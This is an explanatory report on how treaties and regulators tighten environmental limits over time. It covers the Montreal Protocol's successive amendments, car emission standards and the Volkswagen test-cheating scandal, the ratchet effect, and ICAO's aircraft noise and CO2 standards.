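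Average contributions over the whole game were about equal with and without the rule, but they rose over time with it and fell without it. By the last round, people under the rule gave over three times as much as people without it when there was one decision per round, and about 1.3 times as much when there were five decisions. Such a rule might benefit a treaty that runs for decades more than a five-round game can show. In simulations by Gallier and colleagues, though, the rise slows and levels off, because cooperative players stop increasing their contributions when others give nothing.

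Dividing each round into five smaller decisions roughly doubled contributions with or without the rule against ever lowering them, and adding the rule did not raise them further. People could give a little, see what the others did, and then decide whether to give more. They could not take back what they had given earlier in the round, so these were the kind of small, irreversible steps that Schelling's argument and Lockwood and Thomas's model support.

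Small steps build trust only if the other members can see them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, found that people who could not properly observe one another's contributions had trouble matching them, which kept group contributions lower. Irreversibility also reduced contributions in the first periods, and if one player began by giving more than the other, the gap lasted. States that start with unequal obligations under a ratchet could face the same problem.

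### Starting with fewer states

States can also begin with strict terms and few members. Suppose five states of equal size would agree to cut a pollutant by at most 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If all five negotiate under a consensus rule, they settle on 10 per cent. If the three most willing states negotiate first, they can agree on 30. The fourth state must then choose between joining at 30 and staying outside. If membership brings something valuable, such as access to the members' markets, it may join, and the fifth may follow. Once they join, the consensus rule prevents them from weakening the required cut unless every other member agrees.

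Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended this approach, known as sequential construction, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Their evidence suggests it helps explain the depth of the European Union and some environmental agreements. Ye and colleagues describe a similar result from a laboratory game by Roberto Weber (2006), in which groups that grew gradually coordinated better than groups that were large from the start.

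The founders need to set demanding terms before they expand, because each new member can block the next tightening. They also have to be important enough to act without the others. In the example, three states that cut by 30 per cent reduce total pollution by 18 per cent, more than the 10 per cent that all five would have managed together. But if the two reluctant states produce four-fifths of the pollution, the founders' cuts reduce the total by only 6 per cent until the others join. Outsiders may also attract the factories that the founders restrict.

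Sequential construction is an answer to a widely assumed trade-off, that a treaty can have many members or demanding terms but not both. The trade-off emerged from the model of international cooperation in Stone, Slantchev and London's *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008), although they did not build it in. In the model, a leading state decides how much to ask of its partners, knowing that some will stay out if it asks too much. A very powerful leader gathers a small group that contributes a lot, while a weaker one settles for a broad group that contributes less. Stone and colleagues note that in the climate talks at The Hague in 2000, the United States wanted broad membership with modest obligations, while the European Union wanted deeper changes in rich countries and more tolerance for poor ones.

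In that model the leader asks the same level of effort from everyone. Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off can disappear if members may adopt different levels. A reluctant state can then join with a small obligation without lowering the others' obligations. This is harder to arrange for a red line, since a ban that applies to only some members may be worth little to the rest. States could still give some members more time to comply.

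The trade-off is also weaker in real treaties than theory suggests. Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* As expected, treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter countries, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. Negotiators may add strict monitoring mainly when they already expect countries to accept it, which would make monitoring seem less of a deterrent than it is. A treaty can also closely monitor an obligation that everyone already meets, so these results do not show whether states would join as readily if the obligation were hard to meet.

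## How did the Montreal Protocol outgrow its first limits?

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and its limits are now far stricter than those its founders accepted in 1987. This fits poorly with the idea that a treaty must trade strict terms for broad membership. The treaty controls chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which lies in the upper atmosphere and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents.

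The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the original terms. Rich countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years.

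The parties replaced this schedule before the first cut was due. In London in 1990 they agreed that rich countries' consumption should reach zero in 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 and limited consumption in the two years before that to 25 per cent of the 1986 level. The table shows how much a rich country that used 100 units in 1986 could use each year.

| Year | 1987 terms | 1990 terms | 1992 terms |
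|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 485 | 245 | 50 |

The 1998 figure of 65 assumes even use through the year, since the limit would have fallen from 80 to 50 in July. Over the seven years, the final schedule allowed this country about a tenth of what the first would have allowed, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

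The London terms were briefly looser for rich countries than the original ones, although their end point was much stricter. The text reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission has a freeze in 1991 and 1992 and no cut until January 1995, so it dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993. The Copenhagen limits took over in January 1994, so the looser period lasted only six months.

### How the parties change a limit

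Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, which must report within a year. A government that wants stricter limits therefore doesn't have to persuade the others to reopen the subject.

The parties can tighten controls on a substance already on the list by adopting an adjustment under Article 2(9). The secretariat sends out the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the proposal can pass with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the official notice goes out. A government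 that still objects can withdraw from the whole treaty, which takes a year.

The 1987 voting rule favoured large users. The two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few big economies could have blocked a cut together. The text now in force, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), instead requires the two-thirds to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of rich ones, so either group can block an adjustment. If all 198 parties voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes, but about 25 of the roughly 50 rich countries could stop it.

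The parties have never held such a vote and have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule may still have mattered, because a lone objector knew the others could outvote it and so had less to gain by holding out. This is hard to check, since an objection that a government chose not to raise leaves little evidence.

Adding a new substance requires an amendment under Article 2(10), which takes longer than tightening existing limits because states have to ratify it. The stricter CFC limits agreed in London took effect for every party in March 1991. The London Amendment, which added other chemicals, entered into force on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. A state that has not ratified the amendment covering a substance is also not bound by later adjustments to the controls on that substance.

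The 1987 treaty also made the cut to 50 per cent automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. If talks had failed, the limit would therefore still have tightened.

### From London to Kigali

The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed its controls at eight meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's lists *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* and *Amendments*. They adopted adjustments at seven of them and amendments at five.

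| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Zero CFCs by 2000; adds ten more CFCs and two solvents; creates a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero CFCs by 1996; adds methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, which are less damaging substitutes for CFCs |
| Vienna, 1995 | Sets a phase-out of methyl bromide by 2010 in rich countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Moves that date to 2005; requires licences for trade in controlled substances |
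| Beijing, 1999 | Adds bromochloromethane; limits HCFC production as well as consumption |
| Montreal, 2007 | Moves developing countries' HCFC phase-out from 2040 to 2030 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Adds HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | Permits a few more minor uses of HCFCs after the phase-out |

The protocol's scope grew partly because the earlier limits had helped create new problems. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which still damage ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), mainly because the parties were phasing out the older chemicals and more people were buying air conditioners and refrigerators. To justify legally adding a climate pollutant to an ozone treaty, the parties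 relied on the framework convention behind the protocol, which also covers changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate and is more lenient than the CFC rules. Rich countries must cut HFCs to 15 per cent of their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries froze consumption in 2024 and have until 2045 to reach 20 per cent, while a smaller group that includes India freezes in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 15 per cent. No group has to reach zero. By October 2026, 175 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The parties can tighten these limits by adjustment, as they did with CFCs.

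The amendment also gave some countries a reason to delay cutting HFCs. Most developing countries' baselines depend partly on their HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, and the smaller group's on 2024 to 2026. Those years were still to come when they signed, so a country that cut early would have reduced its own later allowance. Economists call this the ratchet effect, though I know of no estimate of how much extra consumption it caused.

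### Why the CFC limits tightened so quickly

New evidence of ozone loss, released soon after governments signed the treaty, helped to tighten its limits. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, but nobody had established its cause, and the negotiators in 1987 largely set it aside. Two weeks after the signing, researchers released results from flights over Antarctica that pointed to chlorine from CFCs as the cause. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most of the treaty's early members were. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told American senators on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, but on 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

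DuPont could afford a phase-out of CFCs better than most companies facing a ban, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it expected to sell the substitutes. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a phase-out would move their customers to newer and more expensive products. Critics of the treaty's heroic reputation emphasize these commercial interests, with some justification. But DuPont had cut back its research into substitutes around 1980, when American regulation began to look unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when international limits looked likely. The prospect of limits therefore helped produce the substitutes that made stricter limits possible.

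Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes the treaty as an adaptive regime in which the limits pushed companies to look for alternatives, and expert panels told governments how much the companies had found. The panels included engineers from industries that used CFCs, who knew which processes could change and could contradict a producer who said that no alternative would work. Electronics companies, for example, had considered CFC-113 almost irreplaceable for cleaning circuit boards. In January 1988 AT&T announced a substitute that included a compound from citrus peel, and the Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom stopped using CFC-113 within about four years. Some companies found that they didn't need to clean the boards at all. Governments could then tighten the limits with much less risk of asking for something impossible.

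It is harder to show that the treaty made the biggest economies go further than they wanted to. The European Community's environment ministers agreed in March 1989 to phase out CFCs by 2000, over a year before the London meeting did. Nine months before the Copenhagen meeting, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would phase them out by the end of 1995. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) examined emission cuts between 1986 and 1989, when the treaty required at most a freeze, and found that many countries had already gone much further. They concluded that the early treaty may have largely recorded what countries were willing to do on their own. An American government study had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because the benefit from avoided skin cancer was so large.

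These findings fit the objection from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that good compliance may reflect easy terms, but they are weaker evidence that the later limits were easy. A country that has stopped using CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, may not want to replace every refrigerator. The American and European governments also expected others to follow under the treaty when they made their announcements, and might have promised less without it.

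### Trade limits and money

Ozone diplomacy would have achieved much less if developing countries had expanded their CFC production while rich ones stopped. The treaty gave them a reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban CFC imports from these countries from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider restricting products made with CFCs, such as electronics. An exporter that stayed outside the treaty could lose its best customers. But a non-party that met the limits and reported its data could ask the parties for an exemption, so a country that cut its CFCs could avoid the restrictions without joining.

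The economist Scott Barrett argues that such restrictions can reverse the usual incentive to let others do the work. Staying out costs a country little when few others have joined, but the cost rises with each new member and becomes high once most of its trading partners belong. The same pressure applies to amendments, because under Article 4(9) a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in it. For HFCs, the trade ban begins only in 2033, which may help explain why 23 parties have not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment.

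China and India wanted financial help as well as market access, and both stayed out of the treaty until the parties agreed in London on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade restrictions were coming into force in the same years, so the record doesn't show how much their decisions were due to the money and how much to the threat of losing markets.

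The fund also has a legal role, because Article 5 makes developing countries' ability to comply depend on the money and technology they receive. If the support is inadequate, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations, and the parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case. Rich countries that want deeper cuts therefore have to keep paying. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million that the Ozone Secretariat counts as carried over from earlier years. Before the decision, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The package is between 41 and 57 per cent of that estimate, though the secretariat describes the support as adequate.

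### Methyl bromide under the same rules

Growers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before they plant crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties brought it under the same reviews, voting rule, trade restrictions and fund as CFCs, and they tightened its limits too. They agreed on a freeze in 1992, and by 1997 they had agreed that rich countries would cut to 75 per cent of the 1991 level in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 30 per cent in 2003 and zero in 2005. On paper, this looks like a slower CFC phase-out.

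The CFC and methyl bromide phase-outs differed in their exemptions. After the CFC phase-out, a use could continue only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. The main example was asthma inhalers. For methyl bromide, the parties allowed "critical uses" where its loss would cause a significant market disruption and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A grower could meet that test by showing that the alternatives would reduce profits too much.

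The United States used the exemption heavily. For 2005, when consumption was supposed to reach zero, the parties authorised American growers to use about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, or 37 per cent of the country's 1991 consumption. That was more than the 30 per cent that countries had generally been allowed to consume in each of the previous two years, although some of it came from existing stocks rather than new production. American exemptions then shrank each year and ended after 2016.

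In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out in the Montreal Protocol* (2010), Brian Gareau attributes the methyl bromide delay largely to the American government's protection of its growers, especially California's strawberry industry, and to a shift in the talks from protecting the public to protecting particular businesses from losses. Longer deadlines had made the treaty acceptable to developing countries, and Mexico could use methyl bromide until 2015. This gave American growers, who feared Mexican competition, an argument for delay.

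Both chemicals went through the same procedures, so the panels and voting rule cannot by themselves explain why CFCs disappeared faster. The comparison suggests that producers' interests mattered a great deal. CFC makers expected to sell the replacements, while strawberry growers expected only higher costs and lower yields. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the right substitute for methyl bromide depends on the soil, the pest and the climate, so no single discovery could serve every user. Scientists were also less certain how much of the gas came from human activity, because oceans and plants release it too.

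The procedures still had some effect. Growers had to apply repeatedly for exemptions and explain why the alternatives would not work, and the parties approved smaller amounts as the evidence changed. The exemption in Article 2H(6) has no such review and has lasted much better. It excludes from the limits the methyl bromide that exporters and port authorities use to keep pests out of traded goods. This use is still roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, far more than the few critical uses that remain. In November 2026 the parties decided that the committee of experts on methyl bromide need report only every two years, unless they ask for more.

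### Emissions that the limits missed

By 2010 the limit on CFC production was zero for every party, apart from exempted uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly in foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent, after 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been declining. The most likely explanation was unreported new production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

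Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) records a fall in emissions after 2018. The episode shows that the tighter limits were more than paper commitments, since the violation was exceptional and governments acted on it. But scientists found the violation, which the countries' own reports had not revealed, because they had instruments in the right places. They could not locate the source of all the increased emissions because too few other regions had such instruments.

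The same weakness affects the newer limits. Factories release HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, when they make other refrigerants. Atmospheric measurements of the gas are higher than reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share observations voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in poorer regions, but could not agree on how these would operate in host countries.

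The Montreal Protocol still permits some harmful emissions. Its 1987 definition of production subtracted only what a country destroyed. A later amendment also subtracted chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Without that exception, a zero limit would have stopped the manufacture of some substitutes. The parties assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of the feedstock would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption and finds that continuing emissions are delaying the recovery. Research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

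The ozone layer is still recovering. Ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization also cites the 2022 assessment's forecast that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

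The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The new assessment's subjects include HFCs and proposals to cool the planet by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, neither of which the 1987 limits covered. If the parties decide to restrict feedstocks, they will probably need to amend the definition of production in Article 1. An amendment could not go through the faster adjustment procedure, and any state that refused to ratify it could keep the old definition.

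## Do car and aircraft standards force new technology or follow it?

The first CFC limits gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, and governments then used those substitutes to justify stricter limits. Car and aircraft regulators have used two kinds of standard. A technology-forcing standard requires performance that no existing product can achieve and gives manufacturers a deadline to achieve it. A technology-following standard requires what some products already achieve, and regulators tighten it after products improve. Either kind can produce a long series of falling limits, but under a technology-following standard those limits may only reflect progress that manufacturers would have made anyway.

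### A deadline that no car could meet

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the best-known American technology-forcing law, according to the research centre Equitable Growth (2016). It required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by 1975, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides (NOx) by 1976. Hydrocarbons and NOx react in sunlight to form smog. Lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. Senator John Sherman Cooper defended the fixed date in an article that the Congressional Record reprinted in 1970: "If you don't fix these standards, you won't get the maximum effort". The car industry called the targets technically impossible and economically disastrous, according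 to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*.

Congress had some reason to doubt the industry. In the 1960s California had tried a technology-following rule, which would require exhaust controls only after at least two devices had passed the state's tests. Carmakers told the state they could not fit the controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from independent companies, and the carmakers then found they could have their own ready for 1966. The US government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep pollution controls off the market. Live Science notes that the case ended in an antitrust settlement. The settlement barred the companies from sharing research on emissions. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, argues that this left the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) short of information just as it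 had to judge what the companies could do.

Most manufacturers adopted the catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system where metals such as platinum turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The French engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined catalysts. The Act made carmakers develop this already known principle into a device that would last for years in an ordinary car, and the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel.

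The targets took much longer to reach than Congress had planned.

| Pollutant | Original target, grams per mile | Limit for 1975 models | When the original target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, or 1983 for models with waivers |
| NOx | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | Phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

The EPA postponed all three targets by a year in 1973, and Congress added another year in 1974. In 1975, the EPA's head, Russell Train, had to decide whether to give carmakers until 1978 to meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide targets, as another article in the Congressional Record explains. He did, partly out of concern that the new catalysts emitted sulphuric acid. Congress wrote a new schedule in 1977 and loosened the NOx target to 1.0 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to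 EPA's timeline, and most of them had a "three-way" catalyst that also broke down NOx. Congress restored the NOx limit of 0.4 grams per mile in 1990.

The Act failed to meet its own timetable. But regulators attached an interim limit to each extension, and the limits for 1975 were strict enough that most new American cars had converters that year. Europe provides a rough comparison. Its governments did not adopt limits that effectively required converters on all new petrol cars until the early 1990s. For much of the time between, European companies fitted converters to cars for export to the United States while selling cars without them at home. Buyers' preferences and the existence of the technology had not been enough to make converters standard in Europe.

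### European diesels on paper and on the road

The European Union has tightened its limits in smaller steps. The table shows the NOx limits for diesel cars beside estimates of average on-road emissions that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, published in the mid-2010s.

| Standard | New models from | NOx limit, g/km | Average on the road, g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
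| Euro 1 | 1992 | 0.97, including hydrocarbons | – |
| Euro 2 | 1996 | 0.7 or 0.9 by engine type, including hydrocarbons | – |
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | About 1.0 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | About 0.8 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | About 0.8 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 0.08 | About 0.6 for early models |
| Euro 7 | November 2026 | 0.08 | – |

Between Euro 3 and Euro 6, the limit fell by 84 per cent, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40 per cent. The average Euro 3 diesel emitted twice its limit, and the average early Euro 6 diesel more than seven times its limit.

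Cars only had to meet the limit in a laboratory test. The test lasted about 20 minutes, with mild temperatures and gentle acceleration, and manufacturers knew in advance how fast the car would go at each moment. They could tune an engine to pass without making it much cleaner in traffic.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

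Volkswagen's fraud explains only part of the European gap, since most brands' diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Many had software that reduced the emission controls in cold or hot weather, which manufacturers said was necessary to protect the engine. The BMW result suggests that the companies could have built cleaner cars but had little reason to under the European test.

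European officials had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and it applied to new models from September 2017. It allowed diesels to emit 0.168 g/km, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 0.08, though regulators later reduced this margin. Critics were right that the margin formally let cars exceed the legal limit, but the road test was still far stricter in practice, because cars could meet the laboratory limit and emit 0.6 g/km on the road. Diesels built for the road test have been much cleaner than the first Euro 6 cars.

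The limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars stopped falling with Euro 7. The European Commission proposed cutting it from 0.08 to 0.06 g/km in 2022, but several governments, including those of France and Italy, objected, and the law adopted in 2024 kept the old limit. The theory of focal points predicts this outcome, since negotiators who could not agree on a new limit could return to the existing one. The cost of change explains it at least as well, because carmakers wanted to spend the money on electric cars. Euro 7 did extend the rules to particles from brakes and tyres.

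### Why a carmaker might hide a better device

If regulators base future limits on the best current cars, a company that builds a cleaner car makes a stricter rule more likely. This is the ratchet effect, which also made people cautious in the public goods experiments by Gallier and colleagues. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), with Soviet factory managers as the standard example. Planners paid managers a bonus for beating a target and then raised the next target.

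In Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and the next target rises by a fraction λ of the overshoot. An extra unit today therefore costs the manager λb in the next period, λ(1 − λ)b in the one after, and so on. With an interest rate of r per period, these losses add up to bλ/(r + λ) in today's money. What remains of the bonus is

b × r / (r + λ)

Suppose the bonus is $60, planners add half of any overshoot to the next target, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The later losses are then worth $50, so the manager works as if the bonus were $10.

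The same reasoning applies to a carmaker that sells a million cars in each of two periods. The limit is 100 units of pollution per car. The company has secretly developed a device that reduces pollution to 60 and costs $50 per car. Buyers will pay $80 more for the cleaner car while other cars are dirtier, but nothing extra once every car has to be as clean. In each period, the company therefore gains $30 million if it fits the device voluntarily and loses $50 million if the law requires it.

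| What the regulator does in the second period | Profit from fitting the device at once | Profit from hiding it in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Requires 60 only if it has seen the device | 30 − 50 = −$20 million | 0 + 30 = $30 million |
| Keeps the limit at 100, as promised | 30 + 30 = $60 million | 0 + 30 = $30 million |
| Requires 60 whatever happens | 30 − 50 = −$20 million | 0 − 50 = −$50 million |

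The company hides the device only in the first row, where the regulator follows the technology. The promise in the second row encourages the company to innovate but leaves its competitors at 100. The fixed deadline in the third row gets the device onto the road early and then makes every company match it. The regulator has to know, or guess, that 60 is possible.

A fixed deadline also has to be believable. Dennis Yao's *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988) studies this problem when the industry knows more than the regulator about what it can achieve. If companies expect a postponement when nobody has a working device, they have a reason to do less research or to conceal the results. In the example, a regulator who always postpones turns the third row into the first. Carmakers may have learned to expect postponements from the extensions of the 1970s, although some of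 the technical problems were real.

Competition can reverse the incentive, as Steven Puller showed in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006). Suppose the other carmakers would have to spend much more than $50 per car to reach 60, and the rule would raise car prices by $90. The company with the device would then gain $40 million in the second period, for a total of $70 million, and would want the regulator to see the device. Honda, then a minor carmaker, was in a similar position in 1972, when it showed the EPA an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

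In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies had coordinated on the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that helps to remove NOx from diesel exhaust, and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. They treated the legal minimum as the most they would do, although they had the technology to do better. Fear of stricter limits may not have been their main motive, since larger tanks also cost money and take up space.

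### How ICAO sets a standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets limits for aircraft. Its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection does the technical work and advises ICAO's governing Council on environmental matters, according to ICAO's *Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection* (2025). Governments nominate the committee's members, and manufacturers, airlines and environmental groups take part as observers. The committee meets about every three years to consider possible limits. It assesses each one's technical feasibility, environmental benefit and cost, and whether it would make another problem worse, as when a quieter engine burns more fuel.

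If the committee recommends a limit, the Council can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The limit then takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval, so parliaments do not have to ratify it. The Council had 36 members when it adopted the latest standards in March 2026 and has since expanded to 40 (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*).

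A state that will not apply an ICAO standard can file a "difference", a notice that its rules depart from the standard. This works much like an opt-out, except that other countries no longer have to recognise the state's certificates for aircraft that fall below the minimum, and an aircraft that cannot fly abroad is hard to sell. A state may also file a difference because its rules are stricter.

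The procedure has regularly produced tighter limits. In the table, noise is the margin below the 1977 limits, added up over three measuring points around a runway. NOx is in grams per kilonewton of thrust for a typical engine, over a standard landing and take-off.

| Limit | First applied | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2006 | 10 decibels below the 1977 limits |
| Noise | 2017 | 17 decibels below |
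| Noise | 2029 | 23 decibels below for large aircraft, 19 for small ones |
| NOx | 1986 | 100 |
| NOx | 1996 | 80 |
| NOx | 2004 | 67 |
| NOx | 2008 | 59 |
| NOx | 2014 | 50 |
| CO2 | 2020 | First limit for new designs |
| CO2 | End of 2031 | 10 per cent stricter for large aircraft, 3 per cent for small ones |

The NOx limit halved for the typical engine in the table, which has a pressure ratio of 30, but it fell less for the most fuel-efficient engines. These compress air to higher pressures, which produces more NOx, so the formula gives them a higher limit. At a pressure ratio of 50, the limit fell from 140 to about 90, a cut of 36 per cent. The committee last recommended a stricter NOx limit in 2010, and ICAO plans to develop new options between 2025 and 2028.

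Aircraft noise limits have mostly followed engine technology. According to ICAO's own history, new engines with a higher bypass ratio, which send more air around the core, saved fuel and happened to be quieter. This allowed ICAO to tighten the limits in 1977. The latest tightening looks similar. Rutherford (2025), in *The International Civil Aviation Organization's CAEP/13 aircraft noise standards*, notes that many of the newest designs already beat the 2017 limits by 10 to 15 decibels, so a limit 6 decibels tighter should not require major manufacturers to change much. The new limit covers only designs submitted from 2029, and certification takes four or five years.

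Some governments made the noise limits more demanding by applying them to aircraft already in service. The United States banned the noisiest category of jets in 1985 and the second noisiest in 2000. The EU, Japan, Australia and others restricted the second category in 2002. ICAO had supplied the categories, but these national and EU rules made airlines retire or modify old jets.

### Whether the CO2 limit changed anything

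ICAO's members asked for a CO2 standard in 2010, and the committee agreed on one in 2016. According to International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* (2017), the standard applies to new designs from 2020 and to existing designs from 2023, and from 2028 manufacturers may no longer produce aircraft that do not comply. In practice, the 2023 date matters only for existing designs that manufacturers modify. The standard measures the fuel an aircraft burns per kilometre while cruising, adjusted for the size of its cabin, and allows heavier aircraft to burn more.

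Environmental groups objected at once that new aircraft already complied. ICSA, a coalition of these groups, predicted in *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*, a paper to ICAO's 2016 Assembly, that every new design certified after 2020 would meet the limit without extra effort. It pointed out that the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX already beat the limit that would apply to them in 2028. ICSA blamed the weak limit on the committee's 2013 decision to consider only technology that would have reached level 8 on a nine-level readiness scale by 2016. At that level, a complete system has already passed its tests.

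Later measurements largely support this. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) estimated that in 2019 the average new aircraft was already 6 per cent better than the 2028 limit, and that in 2024 it was 8 per cent better. Average fuel efficiency barely improved between those years, even though the standard for new designs had taken effect, because manufacturers introduced so few new models. The paper comes from the ICCT, which campaigns for stricter limits, but American regulators reached a similar conclusion under a government less sympathetic to such limits. The EPA acknowledged that many American aircraft already met the standard when ICAO adopted it in 2017. Hart Energy reported that the agency projected no reduction in emissions when it copied the standard into US law in 2020.

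The policy guide *International* says the UN's aviation carbon standard requires a 4 per cent cut in fuel use between 2015 and 2028. But that cut is measured against the average aircraft of 2015, and airlines were going to buy more efficient aircraft anyway because fuel is one of their largest costs. In the BusinessGreen article *UN says aviation carbon standard close to takeoff*, an industry representative said the standard "mandates what were previously voluntary actions".

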